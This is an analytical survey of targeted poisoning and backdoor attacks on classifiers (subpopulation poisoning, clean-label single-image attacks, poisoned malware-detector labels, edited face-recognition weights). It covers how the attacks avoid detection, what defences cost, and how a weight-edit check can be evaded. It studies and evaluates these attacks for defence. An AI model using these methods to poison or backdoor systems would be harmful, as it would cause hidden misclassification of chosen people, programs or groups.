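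A second bound is tighter when some groups are rare. If the rarest group makes up a fraction w of the population, an attack with fewer than 2wn examples suffices with probability at least 1 − exp(−wn/2). For n = 1,000 examples, five groups and a rarest group of 1%, this means 20 mislabelled examples instead of 200, with a stated probability of 99.3%. The exponent looks slightly too generous, because the standard form of the inequality behind it gives exp(−wn/3). *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard form for a similar theorem. It lowers the probability in this example to 96%, so the attack would still nearly always work.

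A locally dependent learner has zero collateral loss, because its answer for one group never depends on examples from another. Collateral loss is therefore a rough test of whether the theorem applies. Jagielski and colleagues list nearest-neighbour methods and some very large linear models as locally dependent, and suggest that neural networks may be too. If the collateral losses in their experiments are real, those networks were only partly local. The target losses also suggest this, since no group fell to 0% accuracy even at α = 2, with twice as many wrong labels as right ones.

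The theorem also does not account for people checking the data. A carefully checked validation set that covers the vulnerable groups would show which labels are genuine, but the defender would have to know which groups to include.

Existing defences face the same ambiguity in practice. TRIM, for example, repeatedly discards the training examples that the model fits worst. In an artificial case with 20 genuine examples and 30 mislabelled ones in the target group, the model fit the mislabelled majority, and TRIM discarded the genuine examples as outliers. On real data, TRIM sometimes worked well, cutting the accuracy loss on one targeted face cluster from 48 points to zero, and sometimes had no effect.

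A defence can also cause more collateral loss than the attack. In one experiment, activation clustering, which looks for unusual groups of examples based on the network's activations, found every mislabelled face but removed 25.7% of the training set along with them. Target loss fell only from 22.2 to 18.8 points. Collateral loss was 3.8 points, compared with an average of 0.3 points for the same kind of model without a defence.

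### Which groups are easiest to attack

The groups in these experiments varied widely in how much accuracy they lost, and Jagielski and colleagues did not establish why. In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) measured how many poisoned examples, as a fraction of the clean training set, it took to make the model misclassify half of the target group. They ran 12,317 such attacks on artificial data and 2,736 on groups from UCI Adult, leaving out groups that the clean model already got wrong.

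Rose and colleagues found that the best predictor of an attack's difficulty was a difference in loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise. They looked for the model that misclassifies the group while fitting the clean data as well as possible, and compared its loss on those data with that of the clean model. If the difference is small, a model can misclassify the group with little extra loss on other inputs, and the attack needs few examples. Neither the group's size nor the clean model's accuracy on it predicted the difficulty well.

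This is close to saying that groups are easy to attack when attacking them causes little collateral damage, which fits the separability argument. It also means that collateral damage makes the attack harder even if nobody checks for it, because the clean examples outside the group counteract the poisoning. But the loss difference is not identical to collateral damage, since it includes the target group, and Rose and colleagues did not report how accurate the poisoned models were outside the target.

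*Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility*, an interactive article from the year before by the same three researchers, shows the effect in two dimensions. A group at the edge of a class is easy to attack because the dividing line can tilt to cut it off. Neighbouring points protect a group in the middle, and the attack on one such group took more than 800 poisoned examples. On the census data, the attack on people who had never married took 1,490 poisoned examples and the attack on divorced craft and repair workers took 281, although the clean model classified both groups perfectly.

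It is hard to describe which kinds of people are vulnerable to these attacks. Among groups of similar size in the census data that the model classified perfectly, Rose and colleagues found that low earners were easier to attack if many people with the same attributes earned more than $50,000, because those high earners already push the model towards misclassifying the low earners. This left much of the variation between groups unexplained. For example, attacking female clerical workers listed as "not in family" required poisoned examples equal to 7% of the training set, compared with 2% for those listed as "unmarried".

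The same mechanism may explain a result in Jagielski and colleagues' 2019 paper. Five of the six annotated groups that their attack damaged most were white men with little education, whom the poisoned model began to class as high earners. The sixth was highly educated white women, whom it began to class as low earners. Jagielski and colleagues think the attack exploited a bias already in the data.

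Rose and colleagues' results all come from linear classifiers. Gupta and colleagues ran 1,626 attacks on a wider range of models, including neural networks for images and text, and found that the size of the group did matter. They used annotated groups and relabelled existing examples instead of adding new ones, so α = 2 means that two thirds of the group's labels are wrong. When the task was to classify online comments as toxic or non-toxic, groups with fewer than 200 training examples lost 1 to 13 points on average, depending on the model, while groups with more than 5,000 lost 82 to 84.

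The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Rose and colleagues counted the examples needed to reach a fixed level of damage. Gupta and colleagues used larger attacks on larger groups, and larger attacks do more damage. A group of 314 comments had about 209 wrong labels, while one of 10,829 had about 7,200. Group size is also confounded with class in the comment data, where all nine groups of more than 5,000 comments are non-toxic.

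A locally dependent learner would get a group wrong as soon as more than half of the group's labels were wrong. But with two thirds wrong, most of these models hardly changed their answers for the smallest groups, so they must have been relying on similar comments outside the group. This limits how far the impossibility result applies to rare groups defined by annotation.

Attacks on the largest groups would noticeably lower overall accuracy. The largest group, non-toxic comments about women, makes up 11.6% of the training data. If accuracy on this group fell by 83 points, overall accuracy on a similar test set would fall by almost 10 points, unless accuracy on other comments rose.

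### Larger models

Gupta and colleagues mainly tested whether larger models are more vulnerable. At α = 2, target loss was higher in the largest model than in the smallest, by 89% on census data, 45% on comments and 22% on celebrity photographs. The effect was concentrated in medium-sized groups, and model size made almost no difference for the largest groups. For non-toxic comments about Buddhists, a group with 314 training examples, the smallest text model lost 2 points and a medium-sized one lost 82.

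Their explanation is that a larger model can bend its decision boundary around a small group. When they poisoned one cluster in an artificial example, the straight boundary of a simple classifier barely moved, while a 300-node network changed its predictions around that cluster. Jagielski and colleagues offered a similar explanation for their own results. They compared two model sizes on three datasets, and the larger model had the higher target loss on all three.

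If that is the reason, collateral loss should fall as models grow, because a more flexible boundary can leave other inputs unaffected. The evidence is mixed. From the smaller to the larger model in the table above, collateral loss fell from 1.4 to 1.3 points on CIFAR-10, but rose from 0.3 to 2.9 on faces and from −0.29 to 0.53 on film reviews. The target share of new errors rose on CIFAR-10 and fell on faces. Gupta and colleagues report only target loss, so their experiments show that larger models are easier to damage, but not that the damage is more confined to the target.

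### Training methods that favour rare groups

Vulnerability also depends on how the developer trains the model. Some methods try to improve accuracy on rare groups by finding the examples a first model gets wrong and giving them more weight in a second round of training. Mislabelled examples are also hard to fit, so these methods can end up giving more weight to an attacker's examples. Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, tested one such method, Just Train Twice, on photographs of land birds and water birds. The method gave extra weight to 94.6% of the rarest genuine group and 98.2% of the examples planted by a subpopulation attack.

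The attack worked because the planted examples received extra weight. The target group's accuracy fell by 31.4% relative to a clean model, compared with 0.8% when the researchers prevented the extra weighting. Overall accuracy was 66.0% in the first case and 90.8% in the second. A relative fall of 31.4% is at most 31.4 percentage points, so the target group could account for the whole 24.8-point gap only if it made up at least about four fifths of the test set. If it was smaller, the method also increased the accuracy loss on non-target inputs.

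Defences that remove suspicious training examples can lower accuracy on rare groups. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also tested EPIc, which drops isolated examples and therefore many genuine ones from rare groups. Under a subpopulation attack, accuracy on the worst-off group was 55.3% when EPIc ran normally and 59.1% when they stopped it from removing rare examples. Overall accuracy was 94.2% and 94.6%, respectively.

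## Attacks on one chosen image

An attacker's smallest possible target is a single input, such as one photograph or one program that the attacker wants a malware detector to let through. In a test set of 10,000 images, one image accounts for 0.01 percentage points of overall accuracy, far less than the standard error of the score. The score therefore gives almost no information about whether the attack worked.

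Accuracy on the target isn't much more informative, because on one image it can only be 0% or 100%. Researchers instead repeat the attack and count how often the target gets the label the attacker wanted. They may retrain the model several times against the same target to measure how reliable the attack is, or change the target each time to measure how many images it works on. Researchers call both results the attack success rate. The attacks below all poison training data, although flipping bits in a trained model's memory can also make it misclassify one chosen image.

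### One poisoned photograph

In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), Shafahi, Huang and colleagues showed that this kind of attack doesn't need wrong labels. They altered a photograph of a dog so that people still saw a dog, but the network's internal representation of it nearly matched that of a chosen photograph of a fish. A network that learns to label the altered photograph "dog" tends to label the fish "dog" too. Checking the labels doesn't expose this clean-label attack, because they are all correct.

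"Poison Frogs!" tested a data-poisoning attack on a network that tells dogs from fish, retraining only its last layer. Each of the 1,099 attacks targeted a different test image and added one poisoned photograph to the training data. The network misclassified the target every time. Its overall accuracy, originally 99.5%, fell by 0.2 percentage points on average and by 0.4 at worst.

Shafahi and colleagues describe test accuracy as hardly affected. The 0.2-point drop is about two images in a test set of 1,099, and only one of them is the target. On average, each attack seems to have caused about one other error, so the target made up only about half of the new errors. This is weak evidence of real collateral damage, because the reported figure is rounded and a clean network that happened to be slightly better than usual would produce the same result. When an attack has only one target, a single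 extra error anywhere halves the target's share of new errors.

Retraining every layer of a CIFAR-10 network made the attack harder. With 50 poisoned images, about 60% of attacks on birds succeeded. For airplanes, the success rate was 53% on random targets and 70% on the 50 targets that the clean network had classified correctly but with the least confidence. If the 53% comes from 30 trials, as the paper's other rates do, the gap could be due to chance.

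Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, built a limit on collateral damage into the attack. They divide the poisoned model's performance by the clean model's, and the attacker gives up if this "Performance Drop Ratio" is too low. A fixed minimum ratio allows a larger drop in a more accurate classifier, although they intend the ratio to reflect that even a small drop looks suspicious in a very accurate one. With a minimum of 0.98, a classifier with 99% accuracy may lose almost 2 percentage points and one with 60% accuracy only 1.2.

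### An average that fits few targets

*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, revised in September 2026, examines how much success varies between targets. The researchers tried to make a network assign each of the nine wrong labels to each of the first 100 airplanes in the CIFAR-10 test set, for a total of 900 target-label pairs. They ran eight trials per pair, training a new network each time with 1% of the training images poisoned. The attack, gradient matching, alters correctly labelled images so that training on them changes the network's weights much as training on the target with the wrong label would.

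The average success rate was 78.94%. The attack succeeded in all eight trials for 58.67% of the pairs and in at most three trials for 17.44%. Among pairs with at least one failure, the average success rate was 49%.

With only eight trials per pair, a pair that succeeded every time could have a true success rate as low as 69%. But chance alone cannot explain the overall spread. If every pair had the same true success rate of 78.94%, only about 15% of pairs would have succeeded every time and about 1% would have succeeded three times or fewer.

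The average success rate can therefore mislead in the same way as overall accuracy, because both pool cases that behave differently and so depend on the mix of cases. Researchers who happened to draw easy targets would report a higher success rate for the same attack. The owner of one particular image would learn little from either figure.

### Telling easy targets from hard ones

The researchers predict which targets are easy from ordinary training runs, without attacking anything. Ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) is the share of the time that an image gets its correct label during clean training:

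EPA = (1 / MN) × Σₘ Σₙ 1( fₘ,ₙ(x) = y )

Here x is the image, y its correct label and fₘ,ₙ the network from training run m after n passes through the data. For CIFAR-10, each image's EPA is calculated from 4,000 predictions, one after each of the 40 passes in each of 100 runs. An image whose predicted label keeps changing is probably close to a boundary between classes, and a small amount of poison may be enough to move it across.

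They then attacked the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each class, for a total of 72,000 attacks. For airplanes, the success rate was 47.28% on high-EPA images and 93.83% on low-EPA images. Attacks on three car images with EPAs of 0.9988, 0.6775 and 0.0275 succeeded 22%, 90% and 99% of the time.

The third car shows a problem with this comparison. Clean networks labelled it correctly less than 3% of the time, so it had almost no accuracy to lose. An attack that replaces one wrong label with another counts as a success but causes no target accuracy loss. Many low-EPA images must be like this. The clean network misclassifies about 170 of the test set's cats (its accuracy on cats is 82.66%), and the 50 cats with the lowest EPA are probably among them. In 1,135 of the 9,000 pairs of target and label, the clean model already gave the label the attacker wanted. The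 researchers mention excluding these pairs only from a later analysis of which labels are easiest to induce.

Two of their other experiments avoid the problem, and EPA still predicts which images are easier to attack. In the first, they attacked airplane images to make the network classify them as birds, and they limited the lower-EPA group to images that the finished network classified correctly with more than 98% confidence. The attack succeeded on 90.5% of the lower-EPA images and 46.8% of the high-EPA images, although the groups' average EPAs were close, at 0.925 and 0.996. The finished network's average confidence was above 99.8% in both groups, so it did not explain the difference.

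The second experiment retrained only the last layer of a network and used only images that every clean network had classified correctly by the end of training. The bullseye polytope attack succeeded on 94.7% of low-EPA targets and 49.8% of high-EPA ones. Feature collision, the method from *Poison Frogs*, succeeded on 28.4% and 1.2%, respectively.

EPA is better at separating extremes than at ranking ordinary images. Among 200 randomly chosen airplanes, its correlation with attack success was −0.51 for bullseye polytope but only −0.14 for gradient matching, where it explained about 2% of the variation. It failed to predict success on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, where gradient matching towards one label succeeded on 25% of low-EPA images and 66% of high-EPA ones. The researchers attribute this to underfitting, because each class has only 500 training images.

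Adding more poison helped only modestly against hard targets. When the researchers raised the poisoned share from 1% to 5%, the success rate on ten high-EPA images rose from 64% to 73%. On ten low-EPA images, the success rate was still 70% with a poisoned share of 0.1%.

Another way to compare targets is by how many training labels an attacker would have to change. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) defines a dataset's robustness for one test point as the smallest number of changed labels that lets some linear classifier fit the data and give that point the attacker's label. For one handwritten 0, changing two labels out of thousands was enough to allow a linear classifier that labels it 4. This number also measures collateral damage on the training data, because it is the smallest number of training points that such a classifier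 can get wrong under the original labels. Some of those may be points that every linear classifier gets wrong anyway. The definition requires only that a suitable classifier exists, so training on the changed labels might produce a different one.

### Hardest targets or easiest targets

*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* recommends that evaluators report success on the hardest targets, which it calls a worst-case evaluation, meaning the worst case for the attacker. This helps compare attacks, because even a mediocre attack often works on easy targets. Bullseye polytope succeeded about three times as often as feature collision on easy (low-EPA) images, and about 40 times as often on hard (high-EPA) images.

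The worst case for a classifier's defender is an attack on the easiest target. As with subpopulations, an attacker who is not set on one target can look for a vulnerable one, and can calculate EPA just as a defender can. A low success rate on hard targets therefore doesn't show that the classifier is safe. The researchers advise defenders to prioritise low-EPA images. Jagielski and colleagues reported the defender's worst case, the clusters that lost the most accuracy, so their figures are not comparable with success rates on the hardest images.

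It seems best to report results for both the easiest and the hardest targets, along with the number of trials per target. If a paper can report only one figure, it should use hard targets to show that an attack is strong and easy targets to show that a defence works, because a defence can look good on targets that the attack would have missed anyway.

Defenders also can't compute EPA for new inputs, because they won't have the correct labels it requires. The researchers offer a substitute that uses the most frequent predicted label instead, but it predicted attack success less well, with correlations of −0.10 and −0.39 on the same 200 airplane images. Protecting the images with the lowest EPA would often mean protecting ones the model already gets wrong. Images that it classifies correctly but learned unsteadily have more accuracy to lose.

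### Whether similar inputs change too

Suciu and colleagues warn that a poisoned classifier may also misclassify other examples that resemble the target. This would barely change overall accuracy. If an attack on one photograph also caused errors on 20 similar ones in a test set of 10,000, accuracy would fall by only 0.2 percentage points, even though 20 of the 21 new errors would be on images the attacker did not target.

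*Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) tested the attack on photographs of the target object not used to make the poison. When the poison was designed around several photographs of the object, 49.56% of the unseen ones got the attacker's label, over 16 points more than when it was designed around a single photograph. The single-photograph attack must therefore have worked on about a third of the unseen ones.

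That third counts as collateral damage only if the attacker was targeting the one photograph rather than the object in it. Aghakhani and colleagues report that accuracy on other images stayed good, but they measured it mostly on images that look nothing like the target.

A recent study of tabular data has the same limitation. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) attacks models that classify a row of data by reading a set of labelled rows, without training on them. Adding one copy of the target row with the wrong label changed an average of 53% of one model's correct predictions and 65% of another's across 30 datasets. Copies with the correct label changed almost none, so the wrong label caused the changes.

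Alparslan also measured AUC, a score for how well a model ranks one class above the other, on the remaining test rows. It changed by at most 0.001 on average, and by no more than about 0.010 on any dataset. This is good evidence against widespread damage. But each test could include several hundred rows, so a few changed predictions among the target's nearest neighbours would hardly affect the score. Testing those neighbours separately would show whether their predictions changed.

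The same experiments suggest that vulnerability depends on both the model and the target. Alparslan trained three conventional models on the same poisoned rows. One wrong copy changed 98.7% of a random forest's correct predictions, 52% of those of CatBoost (also based on decision trees) and 1.8% of a logistic regression's. CatBoost was vulnerable on largely different datasets from the two table-reading models.

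### What defences cost

Defences against single-image attacks also reduce accuracy on other inputs. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) compared several defences that remove suspicious training data from CIFAR-10. Their own defence, SAGE, needs 22 expert-checked images, 20 clean and two poisoned. It discards training images more similar to the poisoned examples than to the clean ones.

The table shows their results for gradient matching when 500 of the 50,000 images were poisoned, using the middle of three alteration strengths. They tested each defence against 20 attacks.

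| Defence | Successful attacks | Test accuracy | Images removed | Poisoned images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 of 20 | 94.9% | 0 | 0 |
| SAGE | 1 of 20 | 89.9% | 897 | 480 |
| EPIc | 1 of 20 | 87.9% | 20,174 | 60 |
| Deep k-NN | 2 of 20 | 90.1% | 225 | 39 |
| Meta-Sift | 8 of 20 | 89.5% | 1,000 | 51 |

SAGE and EPIc stopped the same number of attacks, but EPIc threw away about 20,100 clean images and SAGE about 420. Success rates alone don't show this difference. They are also imprecise, since a defence that stops all 20 attacks could still have a true failure rate of up to 16%.

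All four defences lowered test accuracy by about 5 to 7 percentage points. On a test set of 10,000 images, a 5-point loss means 500 more errors, while the defence protects one image. For SAGE, the loss ranged from 0.3 to 5.1 points across all the study's single-image attacks on CIFAR-10.

The removals probably did not cause most of the larger losses. SAGE discarded less than 1% of the clean images and Deep k-NN less than 0.4%, which seems too few to lower accuracy by 5 points. Deep k-NN also left 461 of the 500 poisoned images in place, yet successful attacks fell from 19 to two. A difference in how the defended and undefended networks were trained would explain both the lost accuracy and the drop in successful attacks, though the images Deep k-NN removed may have been unusually important. In Han and colleagues' backdoor experiments, which used one training procedure throughout, SAGE lowered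 accuracy by at most 2.4 points. Retraining by the defended procedure without removing any images would separate the effect of the training procedure from that of the removals.

FLARE was the clearest case in those backdoor experiments of a defence that did more harm than good. It cut the attack success rate from around 90% or more to between 5% and 10%, but it also reduced accuracy on ordinary images from about 95% to between 46% and 55%.

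Aghakhani and colleagues found a similar trade-off for the bullseye polytope attack. Only 1% of the training data was poisoned, but to stop the attack completely, Deep k-NN had to remove 5% of the data and another filter had to remove 10%. Deep k-NN therefore discarded four clean images for every poisoned one.

### Malware detectors

In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested single-target poisoning on eight malware detectors. Developers often train such detectors on labels from antivirus software. The attacker makes slightly altered copies of a chosen program, tricks the antivirus software into mislabeling them, and adds them to the training data. The detector then misjudges the original, unaltered program.

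The first attacks separately targeted the WannaCry malware and a harmless component of Kaspersky's antivirus software. The labels came from 13 antivirus engines combined. With five poisoned copies, four of the eight detectors missed WannaCry and six wrongly flagged the Kaspersky component. With 100 copies, about 0.06% of the training data, both attacks succeeded on all eight.

Two programs are too few to show how much results vary between targets, so Yang and colleagues also attacked 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs at once. The average success rate rose from 56.25% with five copies per target to 92.08% with 100. The 0.06% figure is per target, and the poison for all 60 made up 3.7% of the training data. With five copies, success ranged from 23% on one detector to 85% on another, so it again depended on the model as well as the target.

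F1 on about 48,000 test programs averaged 97.43% for the clean detectors and 97.37% after the attack on 60 targets, a drop of 0.06 points. The targets came from the test set, and if they were still in it, misclassifying 55 of them would alone lower F1 by about 0.1 points. The average therefore shows no sign of collateral loss. The attack on only WannaCry lowered F1 by 0.12 points, twice as much as the attack on all 60, so differences this small are probably noise.

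Some individual detectors changed more than the average. After the attack on 60 targets, F1 fell by 0.42 points for two detectors and rose by 0.48 for a third. A loss of 0.42 points corresponds to about 200 programs, far more than the number of targets. Yang and colleagues do not report how much the clean detectors vary between runs, so it is unclear whether the attack caused the two drops.

They also tried six defences, which gave only modest protection, leaving average attack success rates of 82% to 87%. Most of these defences remove the most suspicious 5% of samples in each class. Since only 3.7% of the data was poisoned, even a perfect filter would have discarded some clean programs, and these filters evidently missed much of the poison. The study reports no F1 scores for the defended detectors, so it is unknown how much accuracy they lost.

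## A face recognition model that fails only for chosen people

Someone who wants to get past a security camera needs an attack that works on any ordinary picture of them, not just one photograph, because the camera takes a new picture each time. Zehavi and Shamir (2023), in *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, showed how to make a face recognition model fail for chosen people by editing the weights of its last layer, without any training or change to anyone's appearance. Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir revised the paper in 2024, strengthening one of its two attacks and adding a way to avoid detection.

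### Accuracy over pairs

A face recognition system has to handle people it never saw in training, so it decides whether two photographs show the same person rather than choosing from a fixed list of names. The kind that Zehavi and Shamir attacked, a Siamese network, uses the same neural network to turn each photograph into a list of 512 numbers. These numbers define a direction in feature space. If the angle between the two directions is below a threshold, the system reports a match. To identify a passer-by, it compares the new photograph with every picture in an archive.

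Each input is therefore a pair of photographs, and accuracy is the share of pairs that the system judges correctly. The usual test set is *Labeled Faces in the Wild* (Huang, Ramesh and colleagues, 2007), or LFW. It has 3,000 pairs of photographs of the same person and 3,000 of different people. FaceNet, the system under attack, scores 99.35%, so it gets 39 of the 6,000 pairs wrong.

One attack "shatters" a person, so that the model no longer matches any two different photographs of them. A camera fails to recognise them from an archive picture, and a network of cameras cannot link one sighting to the next. The other attack "merges" two people, so that one of them could unlock the other's phone. Zehavi and Shamir call both attacks backdoors, although the trigger is an ordinary face rather than a pattern added to the image.

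### Two formulas and what satisfies them

Let T be the target's photographs, O everyone else's, V the original system and V′ the attacked one. Acc(V, X, Y) is the probability that V is right about a pair made of one random photograph from X and one from Y. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker's two goals for shattering are

effectiveness: Acc(V′, T, T) < 0.01

preserved accuracy: Acc(V′, O, O) ≈ Acc(V, O, O)

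For merging, the first condition becomes Acc(V′, T₁, T₂) < 0.01, where T₁ and T₂ are the photographs of the two people. O excludes both people's photographs.

A system that always answers "different people" is useless, yet it meets both shattering goals as literally written. It is wrong about every pair from T, as the attacker wants, and right about nearly every pair from O, because two photographs drawn at random from thousands of people almost never show the same person. With 5,000 people photographed equally often, it would score 99.98%. On LFW it would score only 50%, because half of the pairs there match. The experiments therefore measure collateral loss better than the formula does.

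### Flattening one direction

The feature vectors of one person's photographs point in similar directions, so they form a narrow cone in the feature space. With 512 dimensions, the space has room for a huge number of such cones, nearly all at right angles to each other.

Zehavi and Shamir explain the attack with a globe. The target's photographs are points clustered around the north pole, and the attack flattens the globe onto the plane of the equator. Two points on either side of the pole, which were close together as seen from the centre, then lie in opposite directions. A cluster on the equator hardly moves. Merging uses the same operation along the line between two people's clusters, which puts one cluster on top of the other.

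Flattening removes one of 512 dimensions, so the embedding of an unrelated face loses about 0.2% of its squared length on average. Flattening and the network's last layer are both linear, so an attacker can combine them by changing only that layer's weights.

The effect on a bystander depends on how much they resemble the target. Measure similarity by the cosine of the angle, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. If two photographs of a bystander have similarity s to each other, and each has similarity a to the target's average direction, then shattering the target changes s to

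(s − a²) / (1 − a²)

If s = 0.7, the similarity for a stranger with a = 0.1 falls only to 0.697. For a lookalike with a = 0.5 it falls to 0.6, which could be enough to lose some matches. For the target's own photographs, a² is about equal to s, so the result is close to zero. Collateral loss should therefore fall mostly on people who look like the target, and an average over all non-target people will understate the loss for these lookalikes.

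### Results for single attacks

In the revised version of their paper, Zehavi and colleagues altered a face recognition system so that it would fail to match photographs of a chosen celebrity. They targeted ten celebrities one at a time, and the system failed to match 97.02% to 98.31% of the pairs of photographs of each. They also made the system treat Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson as the same person, and it matched 98.47% of the pairs that put a photograph of one with a photograph of the other. Accuracy on other people usually fell by less than 0.05 percentage points.

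The first version has similar figures for shattering and lower ones for merging. The table gives its results for a FaceNet model trained on one large face collection. SLLFW is a harder variant of LFW in which the pairs of different people look alike.

| Attack | Success on target pairs | Benchmark accuracy before | Benchmark accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random person shattered, LFW | 97.38% | 99.35% | 99.33% |
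| One random person shattered, SLLFW | 99.33% | 94.85% | 94.69% |
| One celebrity shattered, LFW | 96.97–98.29% | 99.35% | 99.25–99.38% |
| Ten celebrities shattered in one model, LFW | 96.30–97.94% | 99.35% | 98.87% |
| One pair of people merged, LFW | 86.18–91.51% | 99.35% | 99.30–99.35% |
| Four pairs merged in one model, LFW | 86.43–90.57% | 99.35% | 99.19% |

Zehavi and Shamir computed each edit from 90% of a person's photographs and tested it on all possible pairs from the other 10%. They repeated this 100 times with different random splits. The ten celebrities had the most photographs in the collection, and Zehavi and Shamir expected them to be the easiest for the network to recognise and so the hardest to attack.

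The paper does not give the match rate for each celebrity before the attack. A similar gap made Dahme's truck results ambiguous, but it matters less here. Even if all 39 of the clean model's errors on LFW were on pairs that should match, it would have missed only 1.3% of those pairs. Unless the celebrities were much harder to recognise than the people in LFW, nearly all of the 97% is target accuracy loss.

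The comparison is also cleaner than in the poisoning studies because the attack edits a finished model, which avoids variation between training runs. But the benchmark is a small sample. A fall of 0.05 points is three pairs out of 6,000, and the standard error of a 99.35% score on that many pairs is 0.10 points.

Shattering one random person lowered accuracy by 0.02 points on LFW and 0.16 on SLLFW. A second FaceNet model, trained on different faces, gained 0.03 points on LFW and lost 0.07 on SLLFW. These differences amount to a few pairs, but the change was worse for both models on SLLFW, the benchmark with the lookalikes. LFW's pairs of different people are mostly easy to tell apart, so the angles can change a good deal before the system misjudges a pair.

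The success rate also depends on the benchmark. It rose from 97.38% on LFW to 99.33% on SLLFW, although the target photographs came from the same collection. The threshold is probably the reason. Zehavi and Shamir set it to maximise accuracy on part of each benchmark, and SLLFW's lookalikes require a stricter threshold, which makes more of the target's pairs fail to match.

### Ten attacks in one model

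Because the edit takes little computation, several attackers could each make one to the same public model without knowing of the others. Zehavi and Shamir simulated this by shattering the ten celebrities one after another, treating the model as clean each time. For each celebrity, the attack's success rate was at most 0.91 percentage points lower than when that celebrity was attacked alone. Accuracy on LFW fell by 0.48 points, to 98.87%.

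The fall they describe as minimal added about 29 wrong pairs to the original 39, so the system made roughly three quarters more mistakes about people nobody had targeted.

Edits made together also seem to lower accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. Shattering the ten celebrities separately lowered accuracy by 0.28 points in total, while shattering them together lowered it by 0.48. For the four merged pairs, the losses were 0.08 points separately and 0.16 together. These gaps amount to a dozen benchmark pairs or fewer, but the geometry predicts them. Flattening several directions also flattens every combination of them, so a bystander who only slightly resembles each of ten targets can still be affected considerably. An attacker who checks the benchmark before and after their own edit would miss most of the combined loss.

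The stronger merging attack in the revised version caused more collateral accuracy loss. With four merged pairs in one model, accuracy fell by 0.37 points to 98.98%, compared with a drop of 0.16 points in the first version.

Khan, Smith and Kulkarni (2026), in *WIP*, a work-in-progress paper on detecting these attacks, targeted many more people. Merging 40 pairs of people in a FaceNet model cut its accuracy on other people from 99.8% to 89.8%, and the model began to match strangers with each other. Shattering 40 people lowered accuracy by only about 3 points. With 57 people shattered, the attack began to fail because the model recognised some of them again. An operator would notice a 10-point loss, so the attack stays hidden only when it has few targets.

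### Pairs that mix the target with someone else

Neither formula covers pairs in which one photograph shows the target and the other shows someone else. The attacker wants the system to keep judging these pairs correctly, so errors on them are collateral loss.

Zehavi and Shamir's experiments do not separately measure errors on mixed pairs either, where one photograph shows a target and the other shows a non-target. They measured attack success only on pairs of photographs of the shattered person, or pairs showing the two merged people, and preserved accuracy on the standard pairs in the LFW benchmark. When choosing random targets, they excluded anyone who also appears in the benchmark, so no mixed pair could occur. The revised version mentions this exclusion only for those experiments, so LFW may contain photographs of the named celebrities, but any errors on them would be counted only in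 the overall score.

Mixed pairs are very common in practice. An archive of 10,000 photographs, 20 of them of the target, contains 190 pairs within the target, 199,600 mixed pairs and about 49.8 million pairs of other people's photographs. Shattering would cause wrong answers on about 186 of the 190 target pairs. If it also caused a wrong answer on one mixed pair in a thousand, that would add about 200 errors, more than the number on target pairs.

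The geometry of shattering gives some reason to expect few such errors. Once the attack removes what the target's photographs have in common, each photograph's vector should point in a more or less random direction, and random directions in 511 dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles to each other. But what remains of a photograph may not be random. If it reflects the lighting or pose, the target could match a stranger photographed in the same light or pose, and the experiments don't rule this out.

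Merging looks riskier because someone who looked a little like both targets before the attack might match both afterward. The merged cluster lies halfway between the two targets, so a third person equally similar to both becomes up to 1.4 times as similar to each.

Two photographs of the same merged person may also fail to match more often, and the paper's measures leave out those pairs too. After the attack, the two people's average directions coincide, so two photographs of Barack Obama should be about as far apart as one of Obama and one of Elon Musk. In the first version, about 14% of the Obama–Musk pairs still failed to match. If this reasoning holds, a similar share of Obama's own pairs would fail, compared with perhaps 1% before the attack, and a phone's owner might notice the increase.

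Zehavi and Shamir could easily have tested all of these pairs, since they already had the photographs. They would only have had to compare the target's pictures with those in LFW and, for merging, compare each person's pictures with one another.

### A benchmark without the target

For pairs, the identity from the first section has a third term, for mixed pairs. If the benchmark does not contain the target, only the loss on other people remains. Using a million pairs instead of 6,000 would reduce the standard error from 0.10 to 0.008 points, but the score would still contain no information about the target.

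Even a benchmark that includes the target may not reveal the attack. LFW has photographs of 5,749 people, but only 1,680 of them appear more than once. The other 4,069 cannot be in a matching pair, so an attacker could shatter any of them without affecting the matching pairs. If a target appeared in three of the 3,000 matching pairs, getting all three wrong would lower the score by 0.05 percentage points. That is less than the effect of known errors in LFW, where at least six pairs labelled as matching show different people. Huang and colleagues leave these errors uncorrected so that new results stay comparable with old ones.

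According to its home page, the LFW collection is not large enough to show that software has been thoroughly tested. It has very few children, very few people over 80, relatively few women, and few or no people of many ethnicities. If the target belongs to one of these groups, the benchmark largely lacks the people most likely to resemble the target, so the score may miss the largest accuracy losses on non-target people.

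An operator who knows whom the system must recognise can do better by testing those people directly. A company could check that two photographs of each employee match, which would expose a shattered employee. The check would miss a merged pair if the second person is an outsider, because nobody would think to include their photograph. The operator of a street camera network has no list of people to test.

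### Looking for the edit

Examining the model itself requires no photographs of the target. Flattening leaves 511 independent directions instead of 512, so Zehavi and colleagues propose checking the last layer for a missing dimension. The revised version of their paper describes how an attacker could avoid this check, so a model that passes may still have been altered.

The attack changes only the model's last layer, which developers often retrain when they adapt a public face model. A difference from a trusted original in that layer alone therefore looks like ordinary retraining. Khan and colleagues add that a mismatched file fingerprint shows that someone changed the model but not whom they targeted.

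Their own defence uses the layers that the attacker did not change. For each pair of photographs, it compares the result from an earlier layer with the result from the last one and raises an alarm if they differ strongly. The defender needs 64 matching and 64 non-matching pairs to learn which distances are normal, but does not need a clean copy of the model. Because the method checks pairs as they arrive, it can detect an attack on someone who is not in any benchmark.

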